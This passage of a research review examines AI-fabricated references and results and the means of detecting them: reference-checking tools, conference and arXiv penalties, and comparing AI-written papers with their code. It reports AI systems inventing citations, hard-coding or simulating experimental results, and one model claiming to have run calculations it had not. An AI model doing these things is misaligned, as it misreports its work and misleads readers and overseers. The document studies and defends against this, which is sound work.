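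The exact rates in Naboulsi's study are uncertain because, for most references, an AI judge with web search decided whether they existed. When checked against Naboulsi's own labels, the judge had caught 78% of the invented references, and 78% of the references it flagged were invented. The models studied had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system. Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven".

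### Ignorance or incentive?

The rival explanation is that models invent references because they don't know the real ones, and much of the evidence fits it. Models reproduce the bibliographic details of famous papers more accurately than those of obscure ones, and the smallest model in a family usually does worst.

But gaps in a model's knowledge don't explain why it answers instead of declining to. In Naboulsi's study, one added sentence told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, although the sentence gave the models no new information about the literature. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference about half the time in Topaz and colleagues' test, which also shows that a model can respond to a gap in its knowledge without inventing something.

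Both explanations are probably partly right. Gaps in a model's knowledge determine which references it would get wrong, and training affects whether it gives them anyway. Kalai and colleagues combine the two explanations when they argue that training and testing reward guessing.

To measure how much ignorance and the reward each contribute to invented references, researchers would have to change the reward while keeping the model's knowledge the same. They could train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions. Raters would judge one copy's answers without looking up the references. For the other copy, someone would look up every reference and mark the answer down for each invented one. If ignorance alone were responsible, the two copies would invent references equally often. If the second copy invented far fewer and still supplied as many real ones, the reward would be the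 more important cause.

When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct instead of seeming correct, accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the original rewards. This supports the idea that a flawed reward makes errors more convincing. However, the new reward did not encourage good explanations in the reading task, and the explanations were generally unconvincing, which alone may explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers.

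Counting invented references would also not show whether they had become harder to catch. Testing that would require readers to judge real and invented references from both copies without knowing which copy produced each one. If readers' *d′* was lower for the copy trained on unchecked approval, the training would have made that copy's invented references harder to tell from real ones, regardless of how many it produced.

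## What helps readers detect fabricated evidence?

A useful aid makes readers less likely to believe fabricated evidence without lowering their belief in genuine evidence. Looking up a claim has the strongest support of the aids researchers have tested. Highlighting doubtful figures also helped in one experiment, while warnings and training have produced smaller or less certain gains. Most of these experiments tested wrong chatbot answers or false news claims, not invented references or data. Readers can check references with a simple procedure, and software can do part of it.

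### Search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults nine questions with answers written by language models. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to search for themselves, using a suggested query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

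| Group | Genuine answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Showing people search results and having them search for themselves lowered the ratings of wrong answers by similar amounts, but only people who searched for themselves gave genuine answers higher ratings. The gap between genuine answers and those with major errors was 0.97 points without search, 1.34 when people were shown results and 1.53 when they searched for themselves. Search therefore helped people tell genuine answers from wrong ones and didn't just make them suspicious.

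About 91% of the search results in both groups included a correct answer, so the quality of the results doesn't explain the advantage of self-directed search. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are wary when a system offers evidence for its own answer, but they didn't test this. The self-directed group also ended up slightly smaller than the others (177 people, compared with 191 and 192), so the extra work may have driven away some less careful participants. The rise in ratings of genuine answers was only just statistically significant, so that finding needs to be replicated.

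Searching takes time and effort. Both search groups also rated the AI lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. The lower ratings were reasonable because two-thirds of the answers were wrong, but Nahar and colleagues see a dilemma for developers, whose product looks worse when users can check it.

People in the experiment had to search, but Ding and colleagues found that people rarely check on their own. The experiment's questions were also easy to answer online. An invented reference is harder to judge because a search for it finds nothing, which can also happen with an obscure but real paper. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Aslett and colleagues in which looking up misinformation could make people believe it more. Google Scholar's entries for non-existent works could have the same effect.

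Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for searching. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the GPT-3.5 users took about half as long. The fifth comparison included a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong, and 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the GPT-3.5 users. All 27 people who received a wrong answer from the model accepted it, and none of them asked again. A current chatbot that searches the web would probably make fewer such errors, but its users might be just as slow to notice them.

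### Highlighting doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colour could prompt people to check. They gave 120 people a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that outputs the probability it assigned to each piece of text. For one group, the tool marked a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

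On the comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green marks and 53% of those who saw only red marks. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so the colours didn't visibly reduce accuracy when the model was right.

The colours helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began with a single question covering the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up. In the two groups with colours, 5 of 24 did so when the model was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The colours also led to a few unnecessary questions and took people some extra time. People rated the tool slightly lower with colours, but the differences could be due to chance.

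However, the researchers made sure the colours were accurate by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the last comparison. Red marks therefore mostly appeared on errors, and a second question usually brought the right answer. People responded sensibly to this good highlighting, although over 40% still chose the wrong car. The experiment doesn't show how often a model's low-probability text is false. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code the model was unsure about.

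Highlighting can also affect trust in correct text. Li and Aral tested a version of it in their experiment and found that it lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low. The colours also disappear when an author pastes a reference into a manuscript, so highlighting helps only the person using the chatbot, not reviewers or readers.

### Warnings

Warning readers takes less effort than a search and doesn't require knowing which items are false. *Fakes of varying shades* (2024), an earlier experiment by Nahar and colleagues, reported that warnings helped people tell false chatbot answers from genuine ones.

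Expressing doubt in a chatbot's answer can also prompt readers to check its source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to half of a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Participants opened the cited source 70% of the time when the answer included the phrase and 30% when it didn't. After opening the source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the source supported it and 16% if the source was unrelated.

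Those results suggest that a prompt to check can undo much of the misplaced trust in citations. But the study had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they couldn't have told the two apart without looking. The prompt also reduced acceptance of answers with good citations from 63% to 57%, while acceptance of those with bad ones fell from 60% to 50%, so at best most of its effect was general caution.

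If a chatbot attached a phrase expressing doubt to every answer, readers would probably learn to ignore it. The phrase is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which requires the model to distinguish the two to some degree.

### Training readers to recognise persuasion

Some training programmes teach people how misinformation persuades, so they can apply the lesson to claims nobody has checked yet. But trainees may learn to doubt everything, as the reanalysis of the Bad News game suggested. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*.

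Researchers used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabrication often appeared together. Their "playbook" describes each group, how common it is and which groups tend to occur together.

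Guo and colleagues then randomly assigned 749 US adults to one of five groups. Two groups studied the playbook and practised on three claims with feedback. One of these also read a reminder that a persuasive strategy doesn't make a claim false. A third group read only the reminder, a fourth was asked to think about accuracy, and the fifth got no briefing. Everyone rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o wrote the other 13 to be false. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

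With the playbook and the reminder, this gap was 0.23 points larger than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AUC rose from about 0.76 to 0.80, which is slightly stronger evidence of a gain but only just significant before any correction for multiple tests. The gap grew by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about subjects participants called unfamiliar, but barely changed on familiar subjects.

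The evidence is clearer that people did not become much more suspicious of true claims. Average belief in those claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the study was large enough to rule out a substantial fall. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points with the full briefing. Any gain from the playbook was therefore in telling true claims from false ones, though it was small and may be limited to unfamiliar subjects. Participants reported how familiar they were with the subjects after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected those reports.

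The reminder may affect whether the playbook helps. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the playbook without the reminder, the model's belief score for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its score for false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, the model became better at telling true claims from false ones. People didn't show this difference between the two versions.

The playbook takes longer than a warning, and only 85% of people assigned to study it finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others. Those who finished may have been more motivated. People also showed little sign of consciously applying the lesson. Those given the full briefing named one of the strategies in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among those given no briefing.

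The bigger problem for readers of research is that the playbook describes political and health rumours, many of which rely on fear or conspiracy. An invented clinical trial usually has the same measured tone as a real one, and although it appeals to authority by citing sources, genuine papers do too. Training in the checks that follow would probably help these readers more, but that would need to be tested separately.

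### Checking a reference

A reader can check a reference in three steps, starting with the quickest:

1. **Does the work exist?** Search for the exact title in a bibliographic database and on the web, and see whether the DOI leads to a work with that title. If nothing turns up, look at the contents page of the journal issue or conference. A Google Scholar entry is not enough unless it leads to the work itself.
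2. **Do the details match?** Compare every author, the title, the year, the journal and the page numbers with the publisher's record. Read the whole author list, not only the first author.
3. **Does the work say what is claimed?** Open the full text, find the relevant passage, and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

If a reader looks in the right places and can't find a cited paper, that is strong evidence that the reference was invented. If the paper exists but its details don't match the citation, the reference could be a composite of several papers or contain an ordinary mistake. Comparing the claim with the paper itself can expose an invented finding attributed to real research, which the first two checks would miss, but people also misreport papers without using AI.

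The third step is the slowest because it requires reading the paper. Many papers are behind paywalls, and the relevant result may be in a table or an appendix. The reader also has to understand the result well enough to decide whether, for example, a study of 40 hospital patients supports a claim about the general public. If the first two steps take a minute or two per reference, a list of 40 takes about an hour. At ten minutes per reference, the third step would add nearly seven hours.

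Checking whether a source supports a claim is also the hardest step to automate. The first two steps compare a short piece of text with a database record, but no database lists every claim that a paper does or doesn't support. A language model can compare a sentence with its source, as Miroyan and colleagues had one do, but it needs the full text and can misjudge the match. Readers need this step because, in a 2023 test cited in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026), the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers.

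None of these steps will reveal that a paper's own data are invented. To detect invented data, readers need the patient-level checks, table detectors and arithmetic tests such as GRIM described earlier.

### Matching references against databases

Most software for the first two steps searches databases for the reference and scores the closest match. Naser's program, for instance, searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and used the formula

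score = 60*T* + 20*A* + 20*Y*

where *T* is the similarity of the titles, *A* the overlap of the authors and *Y* the agreement of the years, each from 0 to 1. *T* is the number of different words that the two titles share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Such a rule can reject a genuine reference. If an author cites a real paper with a 12-word title but leaves out the five-word subtitle, *T* is 7/12. Even if everything else is right, the score is 75, below Naser's main cut-off of 80. The rule can also accept a composite reference, because a real title and year with entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and passes.

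Naser tested the program by having another model search the web for 225 of the references. All 75 that scored at least 80 were real, as were 71 of the 75 that scored from 65 to 79 and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. The middle band made up 58% of all references scoring below 80, so about 60% of those flagged at the main cut-off of 80 were probably real. With a cut-off of 65, only about 11% of the flagged references would be real. The model that checked the references may have made mistakes.

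These proportions would be much worse in published papers, where invented references are rare. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers with 40 references each, and 0.4% of the references are invented. If software catches all 1,600 invented references and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will flag almost 4,000 genuine references. Most flags will be wrong, but people will have to check fewer than 6,000 references by hand instead of 400,000.

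### Judging a reference from its text alone

Naser also trained a classifier that doesn't search any database but uses 27 features of the reference itself, such as the number of authors, the length of the title, the year and whether there is a DOI. In cross-validation, which tests the classifier on references left out of its training, the AUC was 0.876. When Naser trained it on references from nine language models and tested it on references from the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

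No single feature was informative enough for a person to judge a reference by it, but the classifier gains accuracy by combining them. The best was age, with an AUC of 0.619. The references that Naser's program failed to confirm were slightly more recent than the confirmed ones and had fewer authors. Only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

Naser's classifier may perform worse in practice for three reasons. Its labels came from the cut-off of 80, so it learned to predict whether a reference would match a database record well, which is not quite the same as whether the work exists. The models also cited many of the same papers repeatedly. If copies of one reference appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier may have recognised some papers by their combination of features. Finally, all the references came from chatbots' lists, whereas a manuscript's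 reference list follows a house style and contains mostly genuine works.

Even with an AUC of 0.834, the classifier would have limited use by itself. If its scores follow normal curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine references would catch about 39% of invented ones. If one reference in 100 were invented, only about 7% of the references it flagged would be invented. Naser proposes using it as a first filter before database searches, and estimates that this could make 40–60% of those searches unnecessary. But invented references that pass the filter would not get the more reliable check, so filtering makes sense only where searching is expensive.

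### Filtering and preventing invented references

People who use a chatbot to find sources can also ask more than once, because invented references vary from one attempt to the next, while well-known papers keep coming up. In Naser's test, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real record, compared with only 29% of those it gave once. Similarly, 95.6% of titles that three or more models cited were confirmed, compared with 16.5% of titles that only one model cited.

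This filter requires three times as many queries and discards some genuine references, particularly to obscure work. An author who relied on it would mostly cite papers that are already famous. The filter also doesn't help readers of a finished paper, because they can't rerun the conversation that produced the reference list.

It is better to keep the model from writing the reference at all. Szeider built a tool that lets a chatbot search DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and copies the chosen record straight into a file. In three trials with 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", the tool produced a completely correct entry 82.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the same model using ordinary web search. The tool introduced no false details, but web search led to them in 6.7% of cases. In one, the model changed the name Ma'mon Abu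 Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad.

When the model searched DBLP but wrote the entries itself, only 47.1% were correct, mainly because it left out details. So much of the gain came from not letting the model write the final entries. All the papers in the trials were in DBLP, which isn't true of everything a researcher might cite. The tool also copied the wrong paper's record in about 16% of cases, usually because the description fitted several papers. A reader would find this mistake only at the third check.

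### What conferences, arXiv and journals do

Several conferences now reject papers with invented references, using software to flag suspect references and people to confirm them. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, used software to search databases and the web for the references in its submissions. The search raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and gave authors a way to appeal. These rejections partly explain why it turned away more papers than usual before full review. ICLR also requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. Fortune (2026) reports that the conference has hired GPTZero to check future submissions.

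ACL found more than 100 papers with invented references after accepting them for its 2026 meeting. Software flagged possible problems in the final versions, experts confirmed that the cited works didn't exist, and ACL rejected the papers. Reviewers had spotted many other invented references earlier, but without a count of those, no one can calculate what share they caught.

In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) notes that an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. She asks whether one such reference should lead to rejection, retraction or correction, and what it implies about the rest of the paper. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the final reference list, but much weaker evidence that the results are false. The main argument for automatic rejection is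 therefore that it would make authors check their references.

arXiv punishes the authors as well as removing the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, warned that clear evidence of unchecked AI output could bring a one-year ban. Research Information quotes him as saying that each author is responsible for a paper's entire contents, however they produced them. CERN Courier (2026) gives more detail from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson:

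- The standard is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in real numbers.
- An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses.
- After the year is up, authors can ask to return. Some will first have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times.
- If one member of a very large collaboration posts a bad paper, arXiv won't suspend everyone. It expects the collaboration to identify and punish the person responsible.

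The high standard of proof protects honest authors from false alarms, but it will also let some fabrications through. A composite reference with a real title, for example, could pass for a clerical mistake. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In October, Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in two years and that arXiv was limiting how often people could submit because moderators couldn't keep up. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt.

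More automation could ease the load, but Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can also be fooled.

Journals have no common rule for handling published papers with invented references, and by February 2026 publishers had acted on very few of the papers in Topaz's audit. Screening before publication is simpler because an editor can return a manuscript without deciding whether an invented reference invalidates its findings.

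It is too early to tell whether the new penalties deter authors. arXiv could test this by repeating Zhao and colleagues' analysis on papers submitted before and after May 2026. Newer models may also invent fewer references, so a fall in fabricated references would be convincing evidence of deterrence only if it was steeper on arXiv than on similar servers without a ban.

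## How far can human review vouch for AI-written research?

When an AI-written paper passes human review, it shows that a few people in the field found it plausible and interesting enough to accept. That is only weak evidence that the experiments took place as described, because reviewers usually see only the manuscript. People and programs that compared AI-written papers with their code found many numbers that no real experiment had produced. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

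### Three AI-written papers at a workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the AI Scientist, a system that devises a machine-learning experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep-learning ideas that hadn't worked. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

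One of the three manuscripts scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful manuscript as planned, but the organisers said they would otherwise very probably have accepted it. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, so a single success is not impressive. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and thought one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

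People chose which manuscripts to submit but didn't edit them. The team kept the most promising outputs at each stage, and one test for the final three was whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The system did run its experiments, so the workshop paper was AI-written but not wholly fabricated, unlike GPT-4o's study of imaginary cardiac arrest patients. However, the team, not the workshop's reviewers, had checked the code.

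That check mattered because Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common faults, along with undeveloped ideas, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. A reviewer could spot a duplicated figure in the manuscript but would probably need the code to discover that a method didn't match its description.

Acceptance is a noisy signal for human-written papers too. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Lu and colleagues report that one committee accepted only 48% of the papers the other accepted, and 17% of the papers the other rejected.

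### Checking papers against their code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, tested 144 AI-written papers by comparing the reported results with the code. Their method, FabScore, uses a coding agent, which is an AI model that can read files and run programs. The agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the paper's tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim.
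2. It reads the code and any saved logs. This settles some claims, for instance when a log contradicts the paper.
3. It runs the code for claims that are still open.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

A claim is "verified" if the code or its output supports it. "Data fabrication" means that the code used different data from those the paper describes, "experiment fabrication" means that it followed a different procedure, and "result fabrication" means that it produced different numbers. The other two verdicts, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", mean that the claim can't be verified.

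One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method, but the script had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Another paper reported improvements of 15–30% on real datasets, but its repository contained no such experiments, only scores that the AI had typed into the code. A third reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the saved results file showed 2.2.

The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author and some human involvement. The table's percentages are shares of claims, except in the last column.

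| Source | Data fabrication | Experiment fabrication | Result fabrication | Unverifiable | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (30 papers) | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (30) | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (27) | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (27) | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
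| FARS (30) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

FabScore verified 50.0% of all 6,978 claims and classed 21.2% as fabricated. FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others, possibly because it used better models. The AI Scientist papers came from a 2024 version that edited code supplied by people, so their rates don't apply directly to the workshop manuscripts.

At Agents4Science, 11.7% of the claims in accepted papers were fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected ones. But FabScore couldn't verify most claims in the accepted papers, which makes the reviewing look more effective than it may have been. Among claims with a definite verdict, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers contained a fabrication, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

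Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" broadly, for any mismatch between paper and code, including programming mistakes. They had a model sort the cases by cause. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, typed-in or simulated values replaced part of the experiment, and in 64.6% of the data fabrications, made-up data replaced real data. These two groups make up about 590 claims, or 8% of the total, and are the clearest cases of results without a real measurement behind them. Another 24.0% of the experiment fabrications came from wrong formulas, which may be ordinary errors.

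FabScore's detections are reliable. Human experts checked 144 of them in 30 papers and confirmed 142. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications that FabScore had missed, but there were probably many. Another agent, Codex, made more false detections on the same papers, but the experts also confirmed 270 of its detections. Some of that difference may come from Codex dividing the results into more claims, but the 21.2% figure is still likely to be an underestimate. Chen and colleagues didn't test any human-written papers, so their study can't show whether AI-written papers are worse.

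AI reviewers of the Agents4Science papers had questioned only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims (13.8%). Their rate was highest for data fabrication (51.9%) and lowest for experiment fabrication (10.2%). Of the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim, 63.3% were by reviewers who had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and just 4.1% by reviewers who had noticed a mismatch with the code. Human reviewers might have caught more, but if they had read only the manuscript, they couldn't have seen that a script contained typed-in scores.

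### When human reviewers see the code

Human reviewers can find serious problems if they have the same files. In *FARS* (2026), which describes the system with the lowest rates in the table, reviewers compared every claim with the code, logs and raw output. They recorded a formal integrity violation in 16.7% of their 282 reviews and described at least one integrity failure in 44.0%.

These figures are compatible with FabScore's 0.4% because the reviewers were looking for more kinds of problems. Their most common complaint, in 22.7% of reviews, was about experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or unreported unfavourable runs. If an AI system runs an experiment ten times and reports only the best result, FabScore can reproduce the printed number and verify it, but a person who reads the logs can see the other nine runs.

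Other tests support giving reviewers the code and outputs as well as the text. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by three AI agents scored 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when the review covered these files too. Manual checks found experiments too small to be reliable in 26% of Claude Code's papers, 41% of Codex's and 82% of Kimi Code's.

*ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI-written paper whose text alone would have given a reviewer no reason to object. The paper defined its own test, compared its method with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions, but the submitted code crashed when the researchers ran the benchmark's official scoring program. Wen and colleagues found with small models that a well-written explanation can also win approval for a wrong answer.

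### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, readers can sometimes confirm a result without trusting the author or the reviewers, if there is a formal proof, in which every step is written as code. The most popular language for this is Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows logically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians can't personally verify everything they rely on.

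On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

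Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but a Lean proof won't compile if the error breaks one of its steps.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful and reject any proof of it. A reader is more likely to be misled by a correct proof of a different theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper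 contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

Someone has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which can run to thousands of lines. For high-risk cases, Lean's reference manual recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then tests whether the submitted code proves that statement, and can use an independent checker in case Lean itself has a bug. Human reviewers then no longer have to vouch for the proof, but they still have to judge whether the theorem is new and important. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have begun to accept papers in which mathematicians add an explanation to an AI's formal proof.

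### What code, logs and raw data establish

Most empirical research has no equivalent check, because a computer can't confirm that something happened in a hospital or a laboratory. Machine learning comes closest because its experiments are programs, so rerunning the code repeats the measurement, rather than only the analysis as in a clinical trial.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
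|---|---|---|
| Code | The described method produces the reported numbers from the supplied data | Whether the data are real and whether the authors left out other runs |
| Logs | The reported numbers match a recorded run | Whether the run used the described method and whether the log is genuine |
| Raw data | The averages and tests follow from the data, which have no obvious signs of invention | Whether anyone collected the data |
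| Records held by others, such as a hospital | The patients or samples existed | Whether the analysis and conclusions are right |

Software can do some of the routine checking. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes a program that flags any number with three or more decimal places that appears in a paper but in none of its logs, and any claimed gain that the logs record as a loss. These checks would miss made-up results that were recorded in the logs, so the program also searches the experiment code for typed-in scores and for places where the code switches to random data when the real data are missing.

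Logs have to come from the computer that ran the experiment, because an AI model's own account isn't reliable. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports ten answers in which a model stated as fact that it had run a calculation it hadn't run. Two experts confirmed all ten. The researchers found these answers by searching for particular wording, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

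Two recent cases show why access to raw data matters, although neither involved a paper known to be AI-written. Retraction Watch reports that a psychology journal retracted a study of 1,923 adults after its only author refused to share the data with the editors. Critics had noticed problems including chart bars that didn't match their labels, but nobody can check the study without the data. *Science* issued an expression of concern about a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand on chatbots and conspiracy theories after the researchers themselves found inconsistencies in their dataset. They reanalysed the data and say the findings still stand, which other researchers can check if they have the data.

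### Two kinds of mistake

A reader can reject a sound result or accept an invented one, and accepting an invented one can do harm well beyond the original paper. Suppose that four genuine trials of 100 patients each find that a drug makes no difference, and an invented trial of 1,000 patients reports that it cuts deaths by 7 percentage points. A review that weights the trials by size will report a reduction of 5 points, and a guideline panel that relies on the review may recommend a useless drug. Published reviews already contain invented references, so their writers don't always check their sources.

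Retraction may come too late to keep an unreliable paper from being widely cited. A paper claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning collected hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it as unreliable, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Chatbots can also keep retracted findings in circulation. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

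Rejecting sound work also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. FabScore verified 97.9% of the claims in FARS's papers, and a reader who dismissed all AI-written research would lose those results, as well as correct proofs, along with the bad work. Checking the code or data can make readers less likely both to accept bad work and to reject sound work, which greater suspicion alone can't do.

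### Should AI-written research carry a label?

A label disclosing AI use can prompt reviewers to ask for code and logs, and it shows which people are responsible for the work. It may also stop readers from guessing who wrote the text. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) notes that readers who get no information about AI use tend to speculate about authorship when they should be judging the text's quality.

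The main objection to AI labels is that they reduce trust in accurate text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed people 16 headlines, some with an AI label. The label lowered accuracy ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying that a headline was false. It lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, even those written by people, so it made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. Li and Aral likewise found that people trusted identical text less when it had an AI label.

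People who admit to using AI can also lose others' trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI use.

Not every study finds that readers rate a text lower when AI is named as its source. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 people read short texts about nutrition, and naming AI as the source made no difference to their ratings. But only 41.5% of those in the AI group noticed the source, so the result may just mean that readers overlook labels.

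A study of research abstracts had a more encouraging result. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three versions of each abstract: the original, an AI-edited version and a version written entirely by AI. Readers who knew which was which rated all three versions higher than readers who had to guess, and most often preferred the AI-edited version. However, the readers could see that all three versions described the same paper, so the label gave them little reason to doubt that the research was real.

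The label's effect seems to depend on how much work it attributes to AI. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted the headlines because they took "AI-generated" to mean no human had been involved. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, found a similar pattern when six AI models reviewed 150 ICLR submissions. The researchers changed only the statement about AI use. None of the models gave significantly lower ratings when the statement reported AI help with writing, coding or research. All six gave lower ratings when it said AI had done everything, and three also did when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

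Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Reviewers in the *Stroke* essay contest penalised essays they suspected were AI-written, but they were acting on their own guesses.

Readers would be right to trust AI-written research less if it contains invented results more often than human-written research does. Nobody knows whether it does, because FabScore has no human comparison. Even if it does, the gap between FARS and MLR-Agent shows that it would be wrong to distrust all AI systems equally. A label listing what the AI did, who checked it and where to find the code and logs would help readers judge a paper better than the words "AI-generated".

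Even a good label helps only if authors use it. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. At that rate, readers can infer almost nothing about AI use from a missing label. Penalizing disclosure would give authors another reason not to disclose.
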